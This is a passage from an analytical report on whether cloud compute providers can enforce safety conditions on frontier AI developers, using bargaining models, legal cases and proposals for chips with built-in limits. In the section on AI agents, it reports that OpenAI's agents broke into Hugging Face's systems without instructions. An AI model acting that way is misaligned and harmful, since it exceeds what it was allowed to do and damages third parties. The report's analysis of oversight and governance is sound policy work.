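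The court made only a preliminary ruling on whether Parler was likely to win, and Parler later dropped the federal case. The ruling still shows that an American court may enforce a provider's standard terms as written, even when a cut-off threatens the customer's survival. It also shows how hard it is to prove that a provider's stated reason is a pretext. Parler could point to a rival with a larger contract, but it had no evidence that AWS had acted to help that rival.

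AWS had two advantages over Parler that a provider would lack against a frontier developer. Parler's posts were public, so AWS could collect them and show them to a judge without looking at private data. A developer's failure to test a model leaves no similar public evidence. Parler was also a tiny part of AWS's business, which had revenue of about $45 billion in 2020, so AWS lost almost nothing by dropping it. A frontier developer may be its provider's largest customer.

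However, AWS suspended Parler partly because it believed Parler's system for removing posts didn't work, not just because of individual posts. With the right contract, a provider could similarly suspend an AI developer over its testing process.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The second case began on 6 August 2025, when The Guardian, together with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Three months earlier, Microsoft had announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it hired a law firm and began another review.

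On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The company's other work for the Israeli military continued.

Smith said the reviewers had not looked at the customer's data. They used Microsoft's own business records, which showed the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, and found that these supported parts of the article. Microsoft already had the records but did not understand their significance until the newspaper published the article. Usage records may be detailed enough to confirm an accusation against a developer, even though they are too crude to reveal a breach on their own.

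Microsoft also suspended only the services that seemed to support the surveillance, which lost it far less money than ending the whole relationship would have. The suspension came seven weeks after the article. That delay may be reasonable for a review of stored recordings, but it would be slow if an AI model were causing damage every day.

Public pressure was strong in both cases, and employees of both companies had protested. Each customer was also small compared with its provider. This fits the cut-off game's prediction that a provider acts when it has little to lose by acting. But two famous cases are a poor sample, because nobody counts the warnings that providers send in private or the times they decide to do nothing.

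### After AI agents broke into other systems

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is one of the easiest AI harms to fit into existing contracts. AWS and Microsoft expressly forbid customers to break into other people's systems. Such break-ins are also usually illegal, and the other providers' lists of forbidden uses cover illegal activity. It is less clear whether a company "uses" a service to attack someone when its software does so without instructions. That question wouldn't matter under CoreWeave's public policy, which lets it suspend a customer even for an unintended violation.

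It is not clear whether any of OpenAI's compute providers warned, throttled or suspended it after the attack. There is somewhat more evidence about SpaceX and Anthropic. Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice by mid-November, and the two companies expanded their agreements between May and October. But SpaceX's filings and press coverage of its relationship with Anthropic can't show what Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave did about OpenAI, and they probably wouldn't mention a private warning anyway.

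Under its standard terms, AWS could have immediately suspended a customer whose agents had broken into another company. If the agents had been running on CoreWeave's machines, CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI would have barred it from suspending service over the attack unless a court, the police or a regulator had ordered a suspension.

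## Why does actual bargaining power differ from what the models predict?

The bargaining models assume that two companies trade compute for money and that nobody outside the deal can change it. They also assume that each company calculates like a single person and can use any right its contract gives it. Real dealings between compute providers and AI developers differ from the models on all of these points. Some of the differences give the provider more power than the models predict, and others give it less.

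### Suppliers that are also investors, resellers and rivals

Amazon and Google rent compute to Anthropic, own part of the company, sell its models to their own cloud customers and build competing models. In its registration statement, Anthropic calls its cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", Hindustan Times reports.

A model that counts only lost rent understates Amazon's reluctance to cut off Anthropic's compute, because Amazon also owns part of Anthropic. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and holds a stake of roughly 9%, plus notes that it could convert into more shares. Google has invested about $23 billion and holds at least 6.6%. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* put Anthropic's expected value before its share sale at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At the bottom of that range, Amazon's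 9% would be worth $135 billion. If a cutoff lowered Anthropic's value by only a tenth, Amazon would lose $13.5 billion on its shares, which is more than the $11 billion that Anthropic must pay it in an average year.

The shares don't let Amazon or Google vote for safer practices either. Both companies receive non-voting shares, according to thezvi.

A stake also makes the price of compute harder to interpret. In the running example, evenly matched companies agree on a price of $72.5 million a month for a cluster, and each gains $7.5 million from the deal. If the provider is entitled to 10% of the developer's profits, the Nash formula gives a price of about $71.7 million. The provider collects $0.8 million less in rent but gets the same amount back through its shares, so it still gains $7.5 million, as do the developer's other owners together. Someone who saw only the lower price might wrongly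 conclude that the provider had become weaker.

A provider that resells a developer's models can also put pressure on the developer by removing a model from its marketplace. Sales through cloud partners made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters calculates that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar from these sales in 2025. Suppose a provider resells $1 billion of a developer's models each month on those terms, and half of the sales come from a new model released without testing. Removing that model would cost the provider $80 million a month in fees and the developer up to $420 million. The developer would lose less if customers bought the model from it directly, but the provider would still have a cheap sanction limited to the model released in breach of the condition.

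Cloud companies also collect much of the money that customers owe Anthropic. At the end of 2025, customers owed it $909 million, 60% of which was due through cloud partners and other intermediaries, according to Reuters. Anthropic warns that disputes or delays in these payments could hurt its cash flow, so a reseller in a dispute with Anthropic could harm it by delaying payment, without cutting off its computing power.

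Rivalry lowers the provider's cost of a cut-off, whereas ownership raises it, because a provider with its own models may win some of the customers that the developer loses. The table below adds these roles to the earlier cut-off game. The provider needs one month to re-let the cluster, which costs it $0.5 billion, and a breach exposes it to an expected loss of $1 billion. Its 10% stake adds $0.6 billion to the cost of a cut-off, and lost resale fees add $0.2 billion. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

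| Provider's roles | Cost of cutting off | If the developer broke the condition | If the developer kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier only | 0.5 | cuts off | keeps supplying |
| Supplier and investor | 1.1 | keeps supplying | keeps supplying |
| Supplier, investor and reseller | 1.3 | keeps supplying | keeps supplying |
| All three, and a rival that would gain 0.9 | 0.4 | cuts off | keeps supplying |
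| All three, and a rival that would gain 2.0 | −0.7 | cuts off | cuts off |

With these numbers, the threat works properly only if the provider would gain between $0.3 billion and $1.3 billion from customers the developer lost. Below that range, the provider tolerates the breach. Above it, the provider would profit from evicting even a developer that had run every test, unless it expected to lose in court. Google would probably gain more than Amazon from cutting off Anthropic, because its Gemini models compete directly with Claude. Many of Anthropic's customers might go to OpenAI instead, in which case neither Google nor Amazon would gain much from their leaving.

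A cloud provider that competes with an AI developer can put pressure on it without cutting off its compute. NDTV Profit reports Anthropic's warning that cloud providers could favour their own products in pricing, placement and access to computing capacity. A developer would struggle to prove this kind of pressure because it is slow and ambiguous.

### What the cloud companies learn from their partners

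The best evidence on these mixed relationships comes from the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. In January 2024, it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. Its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), but concealed many names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which company a finding describes.

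Bargaining models usually assume either that both sides know everything or that each knows only its own position. In AI partnerships, the cloud provider may know much more about the developer than the developer knows about it. At least one provider could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue, and at least one partnership placed employees of one company inside the other. One provider called its partnership a "crystal ball" that showed what infrastructure AI would need for years ahead.

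This affects safety conditions too. In an earlier example, a provider valued testing at 10 and didn't know whether it would cost the developer 2 or 6. The provider gained an average of 3 if it was honest about that value and 3.5 if it understated it. If the provider knew the developer's cost, it could offer a discount that only just covered that cost and gain an average of almost 6. The two companies would then always agree on testing, but the provider would keep nearly all of the benefit. The FTC documents mostly concern sales and technology, so they don't show that any provider knows what its partner's safety work costs. An engineer working inside the developer could find out, and might also notice a skipped test.

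In at least one partnership, the developer couldn't release a new model through its own service before its partner's cloud offered the model. The cloud company presumably wanted this term for commercial reasons. But if the company could also refuse to offer an untested model, it could use the term to delay the release everywhere, even with no right to withhold compute.

Some of the documents suggest that developers have more power than the models predict. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips at steep discounts, even though a shortage should help a provider by making other customers easy to find. The company may have had reasons beyond their fees to keep such customers. The FTC staff found that developers help cloud companies improve their chips, teach them how to build models and attract other customers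 by association. A provider that values these things loses more than a month's fees when a developer leaves.

Another cloud company was less worried about losing its partner. It noted in an internal document that if the partner defaulted, it could resell the capacity or use it itself. SpaceX's lawyers later made a similar point about Anthropic's machines, but in an argument to a regulator.

The companies supplied information for the study only until September 2024, and some terms have since changed. Microsoft, for instance, has given up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new compute contracts. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner, voted to publish the study but objected to its section on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he argues that a quick study of three partnerships can't support broad conclusions, and he advises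 readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". His objection is fair when applied to the staff's concerns about competition, but weaker against the findings on contract terms and data sharing, which the staff took largely from the companies' own documents.

### Chip makers and lenders

When a developer rents Nvidia chips from a compute provider, Nvidia can change each side's bargaining power even though it isn't a party to the contract. When demand for chips exceeds supply, Nvidia decides which customers receive them first. In the earlier example with outside options, a rival provider's offer worth $35 million a month to the developer cut the price of the cluster from $70 million to $65 million. The rival can make that offer only if it has chips. If Nvidia sends them elsewhere, the price returns to $70 million.

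Nvidia's influence should be greatest over providers such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, which rent out Nvidia chips. Google and Amazon design their own chips, but a developer can't always switch to those, because Nvidia's CUDA software works only with Nvidia's chips and the developer may have to rewrite its own software. Companies that design chips also need someone to manufacture them, and Anthropic says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand.

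A chip maker could in principle require providers to pass safety conditions on to developers. Its leverage would come mainly from future deliveries, since it can't easily take back chips it has already sold. A provider keeps control of the machines it rents out, so it can act against a model that is already running.

Lenders can make a provider less willing to cut off a developer. Suppose a provider has borrowed money to build a cluster, and the lender can demand early repayment if the provider ends its main contract. If replacing the loan would cost $0.8 billion, cutting off the developer would cost the provider $1.3 billion instead of $0.5 billion, and the threat would no longer be believable. The lender may have little interest in safety. If it has first claim on the machines, it could recover much of its money even after a lawsuit had ruined the provider, so it would have more reason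 to worry about missed rent than about an untested model.

A lender might also end up with the developer's machines, as could happen in the $63 billion equipment financing for Anthropic. A developer in such a deal would want a promise that nobody will sell or move the machines before erasing its model weights, but one from the provider alone might not bind a lender that later takes possession.

### The US government and Anthropic

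The clearest case of an outsider changing Anthropic's position began with a fairly small contract, a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, formally designated Anthropic a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and banned contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had publicly given an American company this label.

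The whole contract was worth less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so by the measures in the dependence ledger, the Pentagon was a minor customer that Anthropic could afford to lose. But Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost it billions of dollars, because other customers might also leave. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a related warning in the registration statement that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. The government's power came mostly from its influence over those customers.

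Anthropic's cloud suppliers did not visibly reduce their business with it after the designation. Anthropic agreed its new deal with Amazon in April, a month after the designation, and its current contract with Google dates from the same month. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent it a data centre. These deals suggest that the designation did little to reduce Anthropic's access to compute, though they don't show what the suppliers told the government in private or whether Anthropic had to accept worse terms.

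One likely reason is that the Pentagon's order concerned the use of Anthropic's products. A cloud company that also worked for the Pentagon had to keep Claude out of that work, but it could still rent machines to Anthropic. If the government had banned military contractors from all business with Anthropic, these companies would have had to choose between two important customers. A provider's power over a developer can therefore depend on how a government words an order.

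Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the narrower law covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company openly enforcing limits in its contract, and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public views. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The California ruling covers only one of the two designations, although Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* describes the ban as lifted because of it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only once to create risks for contractors that use Claude.

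Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), so the designation remains in dispute.

The Washington ruling could make developers more wary of some safety conditions. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive didn't matter. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's objection that this reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor". If the ruling stands, a developer that sells to the US government might refuse a condition that it build limits into its models, or ask for a much larger discount to accept it. A condition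 that requires only testing would carry less of this legal risk.

In June, the government acted again, ordering Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models. Jan Karstens, an executive at the software company Avantra, told ITPro that the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on two models at the end of the month, according to Politico reporting summarised in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

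An order like this weakens a developer with take-or-pay contracts. Suppose the cluster in the running example is worth only $60 million a month while the developer can't sell its best model. The developer still owes $72.5 million, so it loses $12.5 million a month and may need its provider to delay payment. The provider could ask for new conditions in return. A developer could protect itself with a clause that reduces its minimum payments while an official order keeps a model off the market.

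### Founders, staff and reputation

In the Nash model, a company would accept any clause for a high enough price. But by its own account, Anthropic agreed in its talks with the Pentagon to drop all its restrictions except the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it then accepted the designation rather than give those up. A provider negotiating with such a developer may find some conditions easy to obtain and others impossible at any price.

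Anthropic's founders can hold such a position even if other shareholders want the money. thezvi reports that they jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. This should make their refusals more believable.

The same reputation can frighten customers. According to the Washington court, an Anthropic executive raised concerns about the use of Claude in a military mission abroad, and the contractor that supplied the software to the Pentagon became alarmed that Anthropic might make it stop working. A compute provider known for enforcing safety conditions could have a similar problem, since every tenant would wonder whether it might be the next to face enforcement.

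Public statements can also harm a company in ways that a model of two companies leaves out. Anthropic tells investors that its executives' views on AI safety have drawn criticism from influential politicians. It lists investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable visa decisions among the possible consequences. But public hostility doesn't always prevent a deal, as SpaceX rented Anthropic a data centre three months after Musk publicly attacked Claude.

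Employees have bargaining power because they can leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, as it had the right to do. Microsoft, OpenAI's main compute provider, offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. During the crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his company had the people, compute, data and rights to continue OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared. The staff's threat was strong partly because Microsoft could offer them the compute they needed.

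Staff could also make a safety condition cheaper for the developer. In the earlier example, the companies left out testing that cost the developer 6 a month and was worth only 4 to the provider. They would include it if the testing persuaded researchers to stay, saving the developer more than 2 a month in hiring costs. Such a saving is plausible because the companies in the FTC study described skilled AI researchers as rare. But employees who own shares may care more about an early release, so staff pressure doesn't always favour safety.

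### Rights that are too costly to use

The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even though Hegseth had found an urgent national security interest. It presumably needed the time because its systems relied on Claude. A compute provider with a clear right to suspend a developer would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because thousands of hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on the developer's models.

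Many of those businesses could be the provider's own customers. In a poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier cut off service the next day. The exact share is uncertain, because Zapier sells software that connects businesses to AI tools and people may exaggerate when they imagine a crisis. Suppose the provider in the cut-off game would also lose $1.2 billion in profit because its cloud customers blamed it for the disruption. Cutting off the developer would then cost it $1.7 billion instead of $0.5 billion, which is more than the $1 billion loss it would avoid.

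This problem gets worse as a developer grows. A widely used model can do more harm if it is unsafe, but cutting it off also disrupts more people. AWS, by contrast, could drop Parler without disrupting critical services such as hospitals. The provider bears only part of the harm from an unsafe model, while its own customers complain immediately about a disruption. Its right to suspend may therefore be least useful against the developers whose models could do the most harm.

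Businesses can reduce this problem by having a second AI supplier ready. Karstens says teams that had planned for a model to disappear "barely noticed" the June shutdown. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run marketplaces that offer models from several developers, so they could help customers prepare a replacement. This would make it easier for a provider to use its right to suspend one developer, and also to steer customers to its own models.

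A right can affect other people's behaviour even if nobody uses it. In the Washington case, the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after installation. The court still counted two facts against Anthropic: it had trained the model, and it could in theory send updates. Similarly, a reclaim right that a provider would never dare to use might scare away a developer's lenders or customers.

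Formal limits can also be weaker than they appear. Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each company can waive its own cap.

### Can better payoffs rescue the models?

A defender of the models could reply that all of these effects belong in the payoffs, and in these cases the reply is convincing. Amazon's shares, resale fees and competing AI models change what it would receive if it cut Anthropic off, and the table above includes such amounts without changing the rule for when a provider acts. Company filings give many of the figures in advance, so the model's predictions can be tested against later events.

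The reply is weaker for Nvidia and governments, because they can choose how to respond to the deal. A fixed payoff can't describe a government that punishes a developer for accepting one safety condition but not another. A model with more players could include such responses, but it would need to specify what each player wants and when it can act, and it would often have several possible outcomes.

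Bargaining models are weakest at accounting for founders' convictions. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, an economist could say that it valued its two restrictions more than the contract and the customers it might lose. Nobody could have measured that value beforehand. If economists infer a payoff only from what the company did, they can make the model fit any decision, so it can't predict what the company will do.

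The simple models still make useful predictions when these problems are small. If Amazon sold most of its shares in Anthropic, its threats to cut off compute should become more believable. If Anthropic made more of its sales directly to customers, having its models removed from a cloud marketplace should hurt it less. The models also predict that developers and compute providers will leave out conditions that mainly protect outsiders, unless a law, an insurer or their own staff makes one of the companies bear part of the harm.

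The models also predict which sanctions a provider will choose. As long as Amazon and Anthropic depend on each other as much as they do now, both would lose heavily from a full cut-off, so a serious safety dispute would be more likely to begin with Amazon delaying a new Claude model on its marketplace than switching off the machines at Rainier.

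## What if the developer can turn to a less demanding provider?

A developer that dislikes a safety condition may be able to rent from a provider that doesn't require it. Chinese companies did something similar after US export rules stopped them from buying the most advanced AI chips. Demand rose in neighbouring countries, where new data centres offered to rent out the same chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Chinese companies were getting round a law rather than a contract clause, but their case shows that large amounts of AI work can move to wherever restrictions are lightest.

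### Why both providers drop the condition

Suppose two providers, A and B, each rent clusters to four developers at the running example's list price of $72.5 million a month. Each cluster earns its provider $7.5 million a month more than it would if rented out by the day. Outside testing costs a developer $6 million a month and is worth only $2 million to its provider, because most of the benefit goes to the public. If only one provider requires testing, two of its developers move to the other, which has room for two more. The table shows A's monthly gain first and B's second, in millions of dollars.

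| | B requires testing | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A requires testing | 38, 38 | 19, 45 |
| A does not | 45, 19 | 30, 30 |

Each provider earns more by dropping the condition, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and earn 30 each, although they would earn 38 each if both kept it.

Lowering the price doesn't help a provider that wants to keep this condition, because it would have to give each developer a discount of 6, which would leave it with 14. If testing were worth 10 to the provider, the discount would be worthwhile and competition wouldn't remove the condition. Competition is therefore most likely to remove conditions that mainly protect outsiders.

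The table assumes that each provider chooses only once. In a longer relationship, a provider that drops the condition gains 7 a month until its rival follows, then loses 8 a month. If the rival takes a year to follow and the interest rate is 1% a month, the gains are worth about 80 today and the later losses about 710. Two patient providers might therefore both keep the condition without discussing it. But each has to be able to see what the other requires, and most large compute contracts are secret.

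### When developers stay where they are

If neither provider has a free cluster, a provider that drops the condition attracts no customers and loses 8 a month. The shortage of compute in late 2026 should therefore protect conditions on existing machines. It gives less protection in contracts for machines that don't exist yet. Anthropic orders most of its compute at least a year ahead, when a provider can still add capacity to win a customer.

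A developer may also prefer the stricter provider. A bank might pay more for a model whose developer could not skip the tests. If such customers brought the developer an extra 7 a month, that would more than cover the cost of testing. This works only if the customers know about the condition.

Moving can also take too long. If an untested model would give the developer a three-month lead over a rival, but a new cluster takes a year to arrive, changing provider would not help. A developer might still move to escape the monthly cost of testing, which comes to 144 over two years. It would stay if it had three months left on a take-or-pay contract, because leaving would cost it 217.5 in rent for machines it no longer used, but it would leave if it had only one month left.

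### Waiting for another provider to act

A condition is also harder to enforce when the developer has several providers. In the cut-off game, a provider that could re-let its cluster in a month lost $0.5 billion by cutting off the developer and avoided an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose this cluster is only 15% of the developer's capacity, and the untested model keeps running on the rest. If the risk falls in proportion to the compute withdrawn, cutting off the developer avoids an expected loss of only $0.15 billion. The provider would still lose $0.5 billion by acting, so it keeps supplying.

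Suppose six such providers supply 90% of the developer's capacity, and the developer would withdraw the model if any three of them cut it off. A disaster would damage the whole industry, so each provider would avoid an expected loss of $1 billion if the model were withdrawn.

| Other providers that cut off the developer | Gain from joining them | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | −0.5 | 0 |
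| Two | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three or more | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Each provider would most like three others to cut off the developer. If no provider expects the others to do so, none will, even though three cut-offs would cost $1.5 billion in total and save the six companies $6 billion.

Making each provider liable for what runs on its own machines would solve part of this problem. A provider could then avoid its whole expected loss by cutting off the developer, whatever the others did. But the model might still run elsewhere, perhaps at a provider in a country without such liability.

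The six contracts could also rely on the same evaluator, so one failed test would give all six providers the right to suspend service. If the providers agreed to use that right together, the agreement would raise competition law problems.

### Can providers agree on a common floor?

The main US competition statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or simply limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm was writing about developers that agree to slow down, but providers that jointly restricted a developer's compute would face the same tests.

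A joint refusal to deal is also called a group boycott. The closest precedent for compute may be *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1961. An industry association had refused to give a company's gas burner its seal of approval, and gas utilities would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The company said the tests were not objective and its competitors had influenced them. The court ruled that these claims, if true, described an illegal boycott.

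Compute providers that refused to serve any developer without a safety certificate would be doing something similar. Some of these providers also sell models that compete with the developers' own. In 1985 the court narrowed the automatic ban, mainly to groups that have market power or control something their competitors need. Five companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so the largest providers might well fit that description.

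Safety is an uncertain defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous structures. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the ruling arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. But according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as "ancillary restraints", meaning limits that support a legitimate joint project.

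Providers that agree on a minimum standard can also end up agreeing not to exceed it. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. An agreement on testing would need to leave each provider free to demand more than the minimum.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of its most powerful models. Holland & Knight notes that he expected some forms of coordination to need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Nine days later, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of illegally coordinating a slowdown. Google and SpaceX are also compute providers, so they have particular reason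 to be careful about agreeing with competitors on conditions.

Officials have offered little legal protection. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", a way to protect established companies from newcomers. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any AI company with a specific concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

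Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. That description doesn't include a joint refusal to supply compute. Congress was still negotiating the bill in late November, and the exemption may not survive.

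Most of the experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One form of guidance is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. Mondaq points out that such guidance binds only the agency that gives it. Courts may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

The legally safest approach is probably for an independent body to publish a testing standard and for each provider to decide by itself whether to require it. But each provider would remain free to drop the requirement, as in the table. A public standard would still help a little, because providers could more easily see who was using it.

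### Do any laws bind compute providers?

A law that made both providers require testing would raise each one's gain from 30 to 38, so the providers might welcome it. The main US and EU laws in force in late 2026 do not impose this requirement.

The United States came closest to imposing a general duty on cloud companies with the customer-identification programme planned under Executive Order 14110. Heim and colleagues note that providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, a year before the White House revoked the order. The proposal also relied on a 2021 order about cyberattacks, so the revocation did not necessarily end it. Its status is unclear, and the department does not appear to have finalised it.

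A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

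The rule also requires chip suppliers to ask who a foreign data centre's customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a supplier must treat a data centre's failure to answer as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting one large job between them. It doesn't seem to combine unrelated jobs at unconnected data centres.

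The new rule is the closest thing to a working know-your-customer duty for compute, but it depends on where a customer is based and who owns the customer, so an American developer could skip every safety test without breaking the rule. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access itself. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that this would apply where the access could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

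The EU's AI Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops an AI system or model or puts it on the market. Renting out machines does not by itself give a company duties under the Act. California's law on the most powerful models, in force since January 2026, also applies to developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers that bought enough compute to train a powerful model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

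A duty on developers has an important advantage over a duty on providers, because it still applies when the developer changes provider. Kasanmascheff reports that a November draft of the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would also set safety standards for developers. Regulators would still have to check whether developers complied, and a provider's records could help. Heim and colleagues stress that duties on providers would need to apply in many countries, or AI work would move to countries with less oversight.

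### When a weak duty lowers safety

A safety duty on only one company in a supply chain can make the final product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which adds safety rules to their earlier game between a model maker and a specialist. In the new version, the two share revenue that rises with the product's final level of safety, and each can pay to improve that level.

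In the simplest example, the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the model maker raises safety from 0 to 0.25, and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Now suppose a law requires the specialist, but not the model maker, to reach 0.49. The model maker stops all its safety work, because the specialist can reach 0.49 alone and still make a tiny profit. The model maker's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to 0.005. The product ends up slightly less safe than it would be without the law.

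Laufer and colleagues find that this effect is larger, and occurs over a wider range of legal minimums, when the model maker gets a larger share of the revenue. They also find that duties on both companies can make everyone better off. If the law requires the model maker to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's payoff rises to 0.25. Each company gains from the other's extra work, but without the law neither could be sure the other would do it.

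A compute provider is like the model maker in that it usually builds its defences before the developer adds its own. If a law set a weak security standard for developers alone, a provider might spend less on protecting model weights and leave the developer to make up the difference. The comparison works best for providers that share in a developer's revenue, as Amazon and Google do when they resell Anthropic's models, and less well for those that receive only a fixed rent.

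The warning doesn't apply well to testing, because a provider normally does no safety testing that it could cut, and a stronger lock doesn't replace a test. The model also includes no rival provider, so we can't use it to tell whether a duty on providers in one country would drive developers to another.

### Limits built into chips

A limit built into the chips would apply at every provider that used them. Some of the necessary parts already exist. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100 counts its own operations, memory use and power consumption. Its designers meant these counters for finding faults, though, and someone who controls the chip's basic software may be able to tamper with them. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Nvidia also announced that month that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, but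 knowing a chip's location isn't enough to tell what the developer is doing with it.

Lawmakers want the defence bill to include the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms for chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, calls these mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, cites this warning and argues that such rules could push foreign customers towards Chinese chips.

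Some researchers propose much stricter controls. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of tiny circuits on each chip would count down a computing allowance and check for a valid licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a separate processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, that would check or restrict what the chip does.

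Whoever issued the licences would gain great power over developers. If Nvidia held the keys, it could stop chips it had already sold. A provider that held the keys would lose as much rent by stopping a customer's chips as it does by cutting off a customer today. Developers might also be reluctant to trust a single government with the keys, especially after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body oversee the system. Several parties would have to approve a change to the rules, which would make abuse harder but could also let one of them block a useful update. If countries didn't trust each other's hardware, each side could supply its own checking processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results.

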